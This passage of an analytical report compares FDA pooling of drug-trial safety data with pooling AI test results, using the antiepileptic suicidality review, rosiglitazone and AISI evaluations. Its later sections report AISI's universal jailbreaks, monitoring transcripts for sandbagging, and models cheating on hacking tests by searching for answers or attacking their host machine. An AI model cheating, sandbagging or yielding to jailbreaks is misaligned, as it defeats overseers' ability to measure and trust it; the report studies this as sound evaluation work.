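- recode older side effects with the latest version of MedDRA.

Recoding is possible because each SDTM row still contains the investigator's original words. No official validation rules exist for pooled SDTM data, so companies reuse the rules for single trials.

Sponsors differ from one another even more, because nobody coordinates their choices. Participants at an FDA-backed workshop in 2019 reported that companies interpret the standards differently and store data that fit no standard column in their own ways. Submissions on the same disease could have very different analysis datasets, according to the workshop's summary, *Advancing the Development and Implementation of Analysis Data Standards* (2019). An analyst pooling several sponsors' trials may therefore do better to build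 new analysis files from the SDTM rows.

Trials can also use different definitions of harm. *Comparative safety profiles of first-line immunotherapy regimens*, a review of seven cancer trials, found that the trials graded side effects on three different versions of the same scale. The trials also used lists of immune-related events that their sponsors or protocols had set in advance. The reviewers kept each trial's list because reclassifying events might have introduced a new bias.

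No file format can correct for differences in how trials looked for side effects. Suppose two drugs each cause palpitations in 10 percent of patients, compared with 5 percent on placebo. The first trial asks every patient about palpitations and finds all the cases. The second waits for patients to mention them and finds 40 percent:

| | Drug | Placebo | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial that asks every patient | 10% | 5% | 2 | 5 points |
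| Trial that waits for complaints | 4% | 2% | 2 | 2 points |

An analyst who compares only the two drug groups will conclude that the first drug is two and a half times as risky, although both drugs carry the same risk. The ratio between the drug and placebo groups within each trial is still correct, because each trial used the same method for both groups. Randomised trials therefore have some protection against differences in detection. Most AI tests have no equivalent of a placebo group, so a difference in method directly affects any comparison between models.

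### A pooled analysis with good formats and weak detection

The FDA's cancer specialists regularly pool trials that companies submitted with their applications. The FDA's *OCE Publications* describes this work as particularly helpful for investigating safety concerns across trials. *Cardiac Adverse Events in Patients Receiving Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* (Dilawari, Krantz and colleagues, 2025) pooled patient-level data from ten randomised trials with 9,244 patients. The trials tested whether four drugs that help the immune system attack tumours could stop early-stage cancer from returning after treatment.

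Of the 5,338 patients who took one of the drugs, 5.7 percent had a cardiac side effect, compared with 4.6 percent of the 3,906 who did not. The relative risk was 1.24 (95 percent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.49). Thirteen patients on the drugs and two in the comparison group died of cardiac side effects. The relative risk of death was 4.76, with a wide confidence interval (1.07 to 21.06) because there were so few deaths.

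The researchers had a common vocabulary in MedDRA, but they still had to decide which terms to group together. For example, they counted cardiac arrest with heart attacks. They put cardiogenic shock (a sudden failure of the heart to pump enough blood) under heart failure in the account of deaths, but under "other cardiac disorders" in the count of all events. Another team could group the same rows differently and report different rates for each condition.

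None of the ten trials routinely monitored patients' hearts, and they differed in how often they checked and what prompted a scan. Dilawari and colleagues conclude that the trials markedly underestimated the true rate of heart damage. More than half of patients with a weakened left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, have no symptoms or go undiagnosed. Perfectly formatted files would not have revealed these cases, because nobody had looked for them.

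### Formats for AI test results

Different testers can get very different scores for the same AI model. Meta's LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The gap arose because the testers used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and scores its answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for a common format.

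A common format for recording AI test results now exists, along with a public database. Each record describes who ran the test, which model they tested, what settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores, along with the tool calls of models that act as agents. One field shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, so an analyst can separate companies' own results from independent ones.

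By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models. The results had arrived in 31 formats. Connecting every pair of formats directly would take 465 converters, while using a common format would take only 31. Converters already exist for three widely used harnesses, including Inspect, AISI's free testing software. An Inspect log records a test's task, model and settings, and the messages and score from each run, so AISI's results already share a layout.

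Every Eval Ever requires few fields, so contributors can leave out information they do not have. This lets the project include many existing results that a stricter rule would exclude, but it also admits some scores that cannot be safely compared. As a volunteer project, it cannot require complete files as the FDA can. It also collects public results, so its size does not show that developers use the format for their confidential tests.

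Other projects standardise what to report but don't prescribe a file format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They cover, for example, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the quality of the grading. Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, add background on an evaluation, such as who ran it, what access they had and who reviewed their work.

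*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. These were among the most detailed public reports at the time. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting partial matches, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. No report fully described how the developer had prompted and equipped its model. All three reports predate STREAM, so the findings cannot measure its uptake.

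In another case from the comparison, the answer format hid a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. The test's creators later ran a harder version that required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. Someone who pooled o3's 59 percent with other models' results on the harder version would greatly overrate o3.

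### What a comparable AI result must record

An analyst can compare two AI test results only if they know how each tester produced them. The most important fields are these:

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and the service or software that ran it | The same weights can give different outputs on different services |
| Task | Question set and answer format | A harder format can lower scores or reveal differences between models |
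| Prompt | Full instructions and any worked examples | Even the order of a prompt's parts can change a score |
| Tools | Software the model could use, with limits on time and computing | A model may solve a task only if it can run code |
| Attempts | Number of attempts and the rule for combining them | Extra attempts can turn a low score into a high one |
| Grader | The person or model that judged answers, and checks on its accuracy | A lenient grader raises scores |
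| Safeguards | Whether refusal training and filters were on or off | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Tester | Developer, institute or another outsider | Developers have a stake in their own results |

Filling in every field does not make results comparable when the tests were run differently. If one developer let its model search the web and another did not, an analyst can see the difference in a good record, but someone would have to rerun the second model's test with web access to learn how it would have done.

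### How five attempts turn 30 percent into 83

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task in a test, and its attempts are independent. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If a tester counts a task as solved when any of the five succeeds, the model will score about 83 percent. Other scoring rules give very different results for the same model:

| Rule for counting a task as solved | Expected score |
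|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 30% |
| At least one of three attempts succeeds | 66% |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 83% |
| At least three of five attempts succeed | 16% |
| All five attempts succeed | 0.2% |

The right way to score five attempts depends on the risk. A hacker who can see at once whether an attack worked may need only one success, so the best of five is a reasonable measure of that danger. Someone who relies on a model's work without checking it would care more about how often all five attempts succeed.

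Mixing scoring rules can reverse a ranking. If one developer reports 83 percent from the best of five attempts and another reports 50 percent from single attempts, the first developer's model looks more capable. But if the second model has a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would score 97 percent on the best of five.

To put both developers' results on the same scale, an analyst needs the outcome of each attempt at each task, not just the number of attempts. The calculation above assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model instead always solves 30 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, it will score 30 percent under either rule. If it has a 60 percent chance on each of half the tasks and no chance on the others, its average is still 30 percent, but its best-of-five score is 49 percent. An average of 30 percent from single attempts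 is therefore compatible with a best-of-five score anywhere between 30 and 83 percent.

### Which AI results need a common format

An institute that tests every model itself has little need for an industry-wide format rule like the FDA's. It chooses the questions, prompts, tools, number of attempts and grader, so it can keep them the same for every developer. It still has to record these choices, because it will change its tests over time and may test some models for longer or with fewer safeguards. But it can do this in its own logs, without any developer's cooperation.

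To combine their results, AISI and CAISI would need to agree on definitions as well as a file layout. That is a small task compared with standardising an industry, because two institutes can settle it between themselves and rerun a sample of each other's tests to check for differences.

Developers' internal evaluations have the greatest need for a common format, because each company can choose its own harness, prompts and scoring rules. The public reports that Reed and colleagues examined left out much of the information an outsider would need to compare them. A useful rule would require the fields listed above and the result of every attempt, since analysts cannot correct for differences in scoring from averages alone. Developers could also run the same public model through their own tests as a reference. If it scored 40 percent in one company's test and 25 percent in another's, analysts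 would know that the tests differed, just as different placebo rates can reveal differences between drug trials.

Such a rule would have to change faster than the FDA's, because several generations of models would be released during a two-year notice period. It would also help only with the results developers hand over. A company that chooses which tests to report can follow the format and still give a misleading picture.

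## Pooling patient records: the FDA's antiepileptic drug analysis

In March 2005, more than a decade before common formats became compulsory, the FDA began asking drug companies for evidence on whether epilepsy medicines made patients more likely to consider or attempt suicide. Some trials had hinted that they did. *FDA Requests Suicidality Event Review For Epilepsy Drugs*, a trade news report in the Pink Sheet, says that the request went to 14 manufacturers and that the agency modelled it on its recent re-examination of antidepressant trials. The FDA eventually pooled records on almost 44,000 patients and found a higher risk among those taking the drugs.

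### How the FDA assembled the records

The FDA's statistical review *Antiepileptic Drugs and Suicidality* (23 May 2008) describes four rounds of letters to sponsors, sent in March 2005, July 2005, May 2006 and January 2007. The final instructions covered every randomised, placebo-controlled trial with at least 30 patients, regardless of the illness or the length of treatment. Sponsors had also tested these drugs for bipolar disorder, migraine, chronic pain and obesity, so only a quarter of the patients in the final pool came from epilepsy trials.

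Each sponsor searched its old trial records for events that might involve suicide. The search covered the period in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug, plus one day after treatment stopped. Every death and every serious adverse event went on the list, and a search for specified strings of text in the adverse event records added more. The sponsor wrote a short narrative of each event, hid which treatment the patient had received, and gave the event one of these codes:

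| Code | Meaning | Counted in the main result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No event | No |
| 1 | Death by suicide | Yes |
| 2 | Suicide attempt | Yes |
| 3 | Preparation for imminent suicidal behaviour | Yes |
| 4 | Suicidal thoughts | Yes |
| 5 | Self-injury, intent unknown | No |
| 6 | Fatal event, too little information | No |
| 7 | Non-fatal event, too little information | No |

The codes gave all the companies one definition of a case, whatever words their investigators had originally used. The companies did the coding themselves, so they could have favoured their own drugs. The main safeguard was to hide from the raters whether each patient had received the drug or a placebo, so that they could not shift cases from one group to the other.

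Sponsors then sent the FDA two datasets. The patient-level dataset had a row for every event, and patients without an event got a row with code 0. Each row identified the trial and the patient, and gave the patient's age, sex, race and treatment, the day of the event, and whether the patient had left the trial early. The trial-level dataset described each trial's design, length, doses and entry criteria.

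Evelyn Mentari, an FDA medical officer, checked and merged the files. She removed children under five, trials shorter than a week and trials with fewer than 20 patients in any group, and sorted the illnesses into epilepsy, psychiatric and other conditions. Sponsors had sent data on 12 drugs, but the review left out vigabatrin, which the FDA had not yet approved. The merged dataset was ready on 7 November 2007, 32 months after the first letter. FDA staff had settled their definitions and main statistical methods before they analysed the data.

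### What the pool showed

The main analysis covered 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 drugs, with 27,863 patients on a drug and 16,029 on placebo. There were 104 cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the drug groups and 38 in the placebo groups. Four patients on the drugs died by suicide, and none on placebo did. Thirty patients on the drugs attempted suicide, compared with eight on placebo.

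The FDA estimated an odds ratio of 1.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.24 to 2.66. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and for events this rare it nearly equals the ratio of the risks. The estimate corresponds to 1.9 extra cases per 1,000 patients taking one of the drugs (0.6 to 3.9). The higher risk appeared within a week of starting treatment and lasted at least 24 weeks, after which the data were too sparse to judge.

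The FDA also ran an analysis that allowed the drugs' effect to differ between trials, which gave an odds ratio of 1.86. Leaving out the most influential trial raised the main estimate to 2.12.

Most sponsors could not have reached this conclusion alone. Of the ten drugs with any cases, eight had odds ratios above 1, but only topiramate and lamotrigine had confidence intervals that excluded 1. The gabapentin trials recorded three cases among 4,932 patients. Divalproex had 11 cases among 1,327 patients on the drug and nine among 992 on placebo, from which the FDA calculated an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.29 to 1.84). *Suicidality and divalproex sodium* (Redden, Pritchett and colleagues, 2011) analysed the same trials for the drug's manufacturer, Abbott, and found cases in only five of the 13 that used a placebo. Abbott's data were compatible with both a protective effect and the 80 percent increase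 the FDA found for the whole class.

With 142 cases, the FDA could estimate the average effect of the 11 drugs but could not reliably tell which were worse. A test for variation in the odds ratio between trials found none, but the agency had expected the test to have little power with so few cases.

On 31 January 2008 the FDA reported in an alert, *Suicidality and Antiepileptic Drugs*, that the drugs roughly doubled the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior. That July its advisers recommended against a black-box warning, the most prominent kind (Psychiatric News, *FDA Committees Advise Against Black-Box Warning on Antiepileptics*). In December the FDA required every manufacturer of these drugs to add an ordinary warning to the label and write a guide for patients (updated alert, *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs*, 2008).

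### Why every row needed a trial identifier

The simplest way to pool the trials is to add up all the drug patients and all the placebo patients. The rates are then 0.37 percent and 0.24 percent, a difference of about 1.4 cases per 1,000 and well short of the FDA's 1.9. The gap arises because the trials differed both in their patients' underlying risk and in the share of patients who received a placebo:

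| Trials in | Cases on drug | Cases on placebo | Placebo cases per 1,000 | Share of patients on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | 23 of 6,787 | 4 of 4,155 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Psychiatric conditions | 57 of 7,025 | 27 of 4,771 | 5.7 | 40% |
| Other conditions | 24 of 14,051 | 7 of 7,103 | 1.0 | 34% |

Psychiatric patients had by far the highest risk even on placebo, and their trials assigned a larger share of patients to placebo than the other trials did. As a result, psychiatric patients made up 30 percent of all placebo patients but only 25 percent of all drug patients. If each type of patient had had the same risk on the drugs as on placebo, the crude rates would have been 2.2 cases per 1,000 on the drugs and 2.4 on placebo. The drugs would have looked slightly protective only because a smaller share of the patients taking them were psychiatric.

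The FDA avoided this by comparing each drug group with the placebo group in the same trial and only then combining the trials. For its estimate of extra cases it used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which takes a weighted average of the differences within trials:

*weight of a trial = drug patients × placebo patients ÷ all patients in the trial*

The estimate rises as the comparison becomes more specific. The middle row below applies the same approach to the three groups of trials in the previous table.

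| Comparison | Extra cases per 1,000 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All drug patients with all placebo patients | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| Within each of the three groups of trials | 1.64 | 1.72 |
| Within each of the 199 trials | 1.79 | 1.80 |

The FDA calculated its headline figure of 1.9 differently. It applied the odds ratio of 1.80 to the placebo rate of 0.24 percent, which gives an adjusted drug rate of 0.43 percent.

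Crude averages can even reverse the direction of a difference. Drug patients in the pool stayed on treatment for an average of 90 days, compared with 87 for placebo patients. After the FDA controlled for differences between trials, the averages were 73 days for drug patients and 77 for placebo patients. Much of the discrepancy came from one long trial of topiramate for obesity, which had 960 patients on the drug and 322 on placebo.

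The same problem can arise when an institute merges AI test runs. If one developer's models were tested mostly on easy tasks and another's mostly on hard ones, the totals would reflect the mix of tasks as well as the models.

The FDA could have calculated the odds ratio of 1.80 using only the number of patients and the number of cases in each trial's two groups. But the cases had to be counted by the same definition across trials, and the sponsors had to go back to individual records to apply it. Individual records also let the FDA study when cases occurred and compare patients by age and sex.

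Some of these finer comparisons used loosely defined categories. The odds ratio was 4.53 in patients outside North America and 1.38 in those within it, one of the largest contrasts in the review. But the FDA had not defined North America for sponsors, so companies may have drawn the boundary differently.

### What the 32 months show about formats and authority

The FDA had no standing format for the data, so it designed a small one for this question. Its position as regulator and the sponsors' records from past trials were enough to obtain the data. The FDA's letters were requests, but the companies receiving them had legal duties to keep records and report safety data. The case therefore does not show how many sponsors would have helped a body without regulatory powers.

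It is also hard to say how much time a common format would have saved, because the review does not report how much of the 32 months went to finding records, writing narratives, coding events or fixing files. A common format would have made merging the data quicker, but people would still have had to read and code the narratives.

A recent FDA inquiry took almost as long, even though common formats were in force by then. In July 2023, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, the agency began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts in patients taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. In 2024 it found no sign of a link but could not exclude a small risk. It later pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients and again found no increase, as Reuters reported in Deccan Herald (2026). On 13 January 2026, 30 months after the investigation began, the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove the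 warning from the drugs' labels. The two periods are not directly comparable because the newer one covers the whole inquiry, including separate analyses by the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors drugs already on sale.

When a dataset takes a long time to assemble, trials can also finish after the cut-off date. In July 2005 the FDA told sponsors to leave out trials that were still running. On 21 November 2007, two weeks after the merged dataset was ready, the maker of lamotrigine sent in three trials that had since finished. They contained one case on the drug and eight on placebo. The company also reported four more cases that its first search had missed in trials it had already submitted.

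Adding this material cut the overall odds ratio from 1.80 to 1.55 (1.09 to 2.21), and lamotrigine's from 2.08 to 1.32. The FDA reported these figures but kept its original dataset for the main result, because it did not know whether other companies had also finished trials since 2005. Including late results only from the companies that offer them would introduce the same selection bias as a voluntary pool. A second request to every sponsor would have solved this but added more delay.

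### Objections to the analysis

Neurologists and psychiatrists soon questioned the result. Hesdorffer and Kanner (2009), in *The FDA alert on suicidality and antiepileptic drugs*, objected that the trials had not collected suicidality data systematically. Trial staff mostly recorded what patients chose to mention. A later review, *Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy*, argues that many cases were therefore missed. It cites a study of patients with treatment-resistant epilepsy in which 1.0 to 4.7 percent had recently attempted suicide, many times the rate in the FDA's pool.

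As in the palpitations example, missed cases don't change the ratio if trials missed the same share in both groups, but the shares may have differed here. About 36 percent of drug patients stopped treatment early, compared with 31 percent of placebo patients. Patients with troublesome side effects may talk to trial staff more often, giving them more chances to mention suicidal thoughts, which would make the drugs look riskier than they are.

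The pattern of cases gives some evidence against this explanation. Staff are more likely to overlook a passing suicidal thought than a suicide attempt, so uneven reporting should mainly have affected thoughts. But the odds ratio was higher for suicidal behaviour, at 2.92 (1.44 to 6.47), than for suicidal thoughts alone, at 1.45 (0.93 to 2.30).

Hesdorffer and Kanner also objected that the FDA had treated 11 drugs with different mechanisms as one class. That objection is sound, because a class average can hide a safe drug. *Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy* goes further and says that the FDA's data showed a protective effect for carbamazepine and valproic acid, a close relative of divalproex. The data do not support that claim, because carbamazepine's odds ratio of 0.65 rests on five cases and has an interval of 0.08 to 4.42, and the interval for divalproex also includes a substantial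 increase in risk.

Studies of ordinary medical records have not settled which antiepileptic drugs carry a higher risk of suicidality. Mula (2022), in *Suicidality and antiepileptic drugs in people with epilepsy*, reviewed 11 such studies and found conflicting results. In one, patients on any of five other drugs, including gabapentin and lamotrigine, had a higher risk than patients on topiramate, which had one of the highest odds ratios in the FDA's trials. Only four of the 11 studies accounted for earlier suicidal behaviour, a strong predictor of later attempts.

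Mula suggests that epilepsy itself, rather than the drugs, explains the association. He cites a British study of 14,059 patients in which epilepsy was linked to suicide attempts even before treatment began. This objection is serious for studies that compare people who take the drugs with people who do not, but weaker for the FDA's analysis, because the placebo patients in the epilepsy trials also had epilepsy and patients were randomly assigned to the drug or placebo.

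### Whether newer trials contradict the FDA

Every epilepsy drug approved since 2008 has carried the class warning, although the FDA's pool included none of them. In *Suicidality Risk of Newer Antiseizure Medications*, Klein, Devinsky and colleagues (2021) examined whether the warning is justified for the newer drugs. They looked for placebo-controlled epilepsy trials of ten drugs but had to exclude five of the drugs, because the trials of two had not assessed suicidality and the trials of the other three had not assessed it prospectively.

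The remaining five drugs had 17 suitable trials with 5,996 patients. Suicidal thoughts occurred in 12 of 4,000 patients on the drugs and 7 of 1,996 on placebo, a risk ratio of 0.75 (0.35 to 1.60). Three patients attempted suicide, all on one of the five drugs, and nobody died by suicide. Klein and colleagues concluded that current evidence does not justify a warning for these drugs.

Their study was too small to contradict the FDA's general finding, which drew on more than seven times as many patients. If the newer drugs had raised the rate of suicidal thoughts by 80 percent, a study of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. The study's confidence interval also includes the FDA's estimate of 1.45 for suicidal thoughts alone.

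The results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. In the epilepsy trials it pooled, the FDA had found an odds ratio of 3.53 for suicidal thoughts and behaviour together, with a very wide confidence interval (1.28 to 12.10). The five newer drugs look unlikely to increase suicidal thoughts by that much. Klein and colleagues did not study the older drugs, so they could not have cleared them.

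The newer trials also involved different patients. According to Afra, a neurologist who wrote a commentary on the study, companies have excluded people at risk of suicide from all trials of these drugs since 2013. Mula similarly considers the findings applicable only to a selected, low-risk group. The FDA's warning led to better measurement of suicide risk in later trials, but those trials no longer include the patients for whom that risk matters most.

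### Patient records compared with summaries

Researchers outside a regulator usually have to pool published totals instead of individual patient records. A long dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), is a test of how much this matters. All the trials with patient-level data came from GSK's own programme, so the case is mainly about the effect of using individual records rather than the effect of pooling across companies.

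In 2007 Nissen and Wolski combined summary data from 42 studies and found that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent (3 to 98 percent), according to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review. Congress held hearings, and European regulators suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA restricted its use but lifted the restrictions in 2013 after a re-analysis of RECORD, a large trial.

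GSK later opened many of its trial records to outside researchers. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained patient-level data for 33 eligible trials with 21,156 patients. They reviewed the adverse event records themselves and counted heart attacks, heart failure and deaths using one set of definitions. They excluded six other trials because the records lacked the standard medical terms needed to identify these events.

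For 29 of the trials, Wallach and colleagues could compare their counts with the summary figures that earlier analysts had used. The patient records showed more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of these trials and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. The summaries had therefore missed some patients who had heart attacks, even though the summaries came from the company that held the full records.

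The estimated effect of the drug changed much less. In trials with both patient records and summaries, Wallach and colleagues got broadly consistent pooled odds ratios from either source. That would happen if the summaries missed a similar share of heart attacks in both groups. Patient records would matter more for estimating how often patients on rosiglitazone have heart attacks than for estimating the drug's effect.

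Adding trials that had only summary data did weaken the result:

| Outcome | Patient-level data only | With summary-only trials added |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74) |
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) | Not estimated |

*Odds ratios with 95 percent confidence intervals.*

The second column includes 103 additional trials for each outcome, so the use of summary data is only one of several possible reasons why the first row shows less evidence of harm in that column. The additional trials were generally small, and many had a high or unclear risk of bias. Wallach and colleagues also suggest that some later trials may have recruited patients with healthier hearts because of the alarm in 2007. They did not attempt the wider analysis for heart failure, the outcome with the clearest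 increase, because publications and study reports covered it too poorly.

### A regulator that worked mostly from summaries

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, has long reviewed applications without the structured patient-level data that the FDA receives. It can request these data but does not get them by default, as Rueckbeil (2024) explained in *Clinical trials raw data pilot*. Companies instead send clinical summaries, or individual patients' data as PDF listings, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Even if a PDF lists every patient in a trial, an analyst would have to extract the data before calculating anything.

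European regulators have approved and withdrawn many drugs on this basis. They acted more severely than the FDA on rosiglitazone, so a regulator can take a safety concern seriously without structured records, but it will find it harder to check a company's analysis or investigate questions the company did not ask.

In 2022 EMA launched a pilot in which selected companies voluntarily submit structured patient-level data with their applications. An interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five procedures, up to December 2023. In a survey, 83 percent of respondents said having the data at submission added value to the assessment. Reviewers could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company, and they considered the data most useful when a drug's benefits and risks were finely balanced. Ninety-three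 percent saw a benefit for choosing which trial sites to inspect.

These are the opinions of participants in a small, voluntary pilot, and they do not establish that EMA made better decisions. The pilot also showed that regulators had limited knowledge of the CDISC standards, which the companies' files followed, and that national agencies needed more statistical programmers. EMA has since extended the pilot until further notice.

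The pilot examines applications one at a time, so it does not test pooling across companies. To do something like the antiepileptic analysis without first writing to every sponsor, EMA would need comparable files on most drugs in a class. The European Commission has proposed a reform that would start to build that collection by requiring companies to submit patient-level data with every initial application to market a drug.

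## Pooling by running the same tests on every AI model

An AI testing institute can give the same tasks to every developer's model, including released models from companies that have signed no agreement, so it does not have to wait for companies to submit comparable data. To do the same with antiepileptic drugs, the FDA would have had to recruit tens of thousands of patients and give many of them a placebo.

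Using the same test for every model also serves part of the purpose of a placebo group. If an institute's grader wrongly rejects a tenth of all correct answers, a model that should score 50 percent scores 45, and one that should score 40 scores 36. Both scores are too low, but their ranking and ratio are correct. The comparison becomes unreliable if the flaw affects some developers' models more than others.

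### Findings from AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published its first broad collection of such results on 18 December 2025, the date of the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Until then, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. Developers gave AISI API access to checkpoints (saved versions of a model), sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version.

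Some of the findings apply to the leading developers as a group. In mid-2024, a model outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments for the first time. By the time of the report, every frontier model that the UK AI Security Institute tested could do so. One company could not have established this by testing only its own models. Because every tested model had the ability, a government worried about it could not control it by regulating a single company. The most advanced models also improved quickly at software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour, completing under 5 percent of them in late 2023 and over 40 percent by mid-2025.

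Safeguards varied much more. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Such an attack makes a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort.

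The ratio compares two single measurements, so it is weak evidence of how much safeguards usually vary. If the first model's developer had fixed the known weakness before the test, the ratio might have been far smaller. AISI also named neither model, so readers cannot tell whether both came from one developer, which would suggest improvement over time, or from two, which could reflect a difference between companies.

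The report also compares two recent models from different developers, which took experts very different amounts of time to jailbreak, even for the same category of request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort companies put into defences and which systems they choose to protect most strongly. AISI works with several developers on safeguards and may have good grounds for this explanation, but the attack times alone would not establish it.

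AISI also examined whether more capable models resist attacks better, using data from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan, an AI security company. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymised models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. In AISI's analysis, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). With around 22 models, this result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one, but it makes a close relationship unlikely. A developer could hardly have investigated this question with only three or four models of its own.

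An institute can also use old transcripts to answer new questions, much as the FDA did with old trial records. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Its automated monitor found no intention to sandbag in the models' written reasoning. If the transcripts were a random sample of independent runs, the true rate of runs with such reasoning would probably be below about 0.1 percent. That limit covers only intentions that a model writes down and the monitor detects.

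### What a best-so-far line leaves out

Many of the report's graphs include a line for the best score so far, which rises only when a model beats all earlier ones. AISI does not label any models or companies.

The highest score is useful for tracking dangerous abilities, because an attacker with a free choice will use the most capable model. But it gives no information about the other models. Suppose the newest models from five developers complete these shares of a set of hacking tasks:

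| | Developers' scores (%) | Best score (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability is widespread | 50, 48, 45, 44, 43 | 50 | 46 |
| One developer is far ahead | 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 50 | 20 |

The line is at 50 in both cases, but they call for different policies. Restricting one company's model would remove most of the danger in the second case and very little in the first. For safeguards, the score to follow is the lowest, not the best, since attackers will look for the weakest system.

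A best-so-far line also tends to rise as an institute tests more models, even if models are not improving. Suppose scores vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the first five models will typically score about 12 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 19 points above it, so the line would rise by seven points without any progress. AISI's largest gains, such as the increase from under 5 to over 40 percent on hour-long software tasks, are too big to explain this way, but a small rise might not reflect better models.

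AISI knows which developer trained each model, so it can compare companies internally, though it chose not to in the report. The missing names limit what outside researchers, customers and other governments can learn. AISI could remove this limit by publishing more, without any new access to models.

### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

AISI had already published evaluations of a few named models, and in 2026 it released a series of hacking results for named models. According to summaries on AISI's blog, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved significantly on multi-step simulated attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. AISI could conclude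 this because it had tested both companies' models in the same way.

One simulation, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Completed attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Anthropic | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Anthropic | 6 |
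| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3 |

The two checkpoints of Anthropic's model differ from each other as much as the newer one differs from OpenAI's model. A gap of this size could easily be luck, because two models that each had a 45 percent chance of completing the attack would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, gives better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

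Some of the comparisons include open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed models from the United States. These results compare two groups of developers, which requires pooling, and they did not depend on submissions from the open models' developers.

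AISI came closer to comparing individual developers in a study of cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. Some models searched the internet for the solution or attacked the computer they were running on. AISI used a second AI model to look for such actions in the transcripts.

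Every model in the study attempted to cheat in some runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. Across developers, cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour. That inference is reasonable, but the results do not identify which techniques matter.

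AISI could compare the actions of all the models, but unequal access limited its study of whether they reasoned about cheating in their chain of thought. It excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from that analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. It included Claude Opus 4.7, but that model decides how much reasoning to write and rarely wrote any about the action that counted as cheating.

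### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It is a public collection of results from 17 benchmarks, which the company's researchers write and run on newly released models. They keep the test questions private so that developers cannot include them in training data, even by accident.

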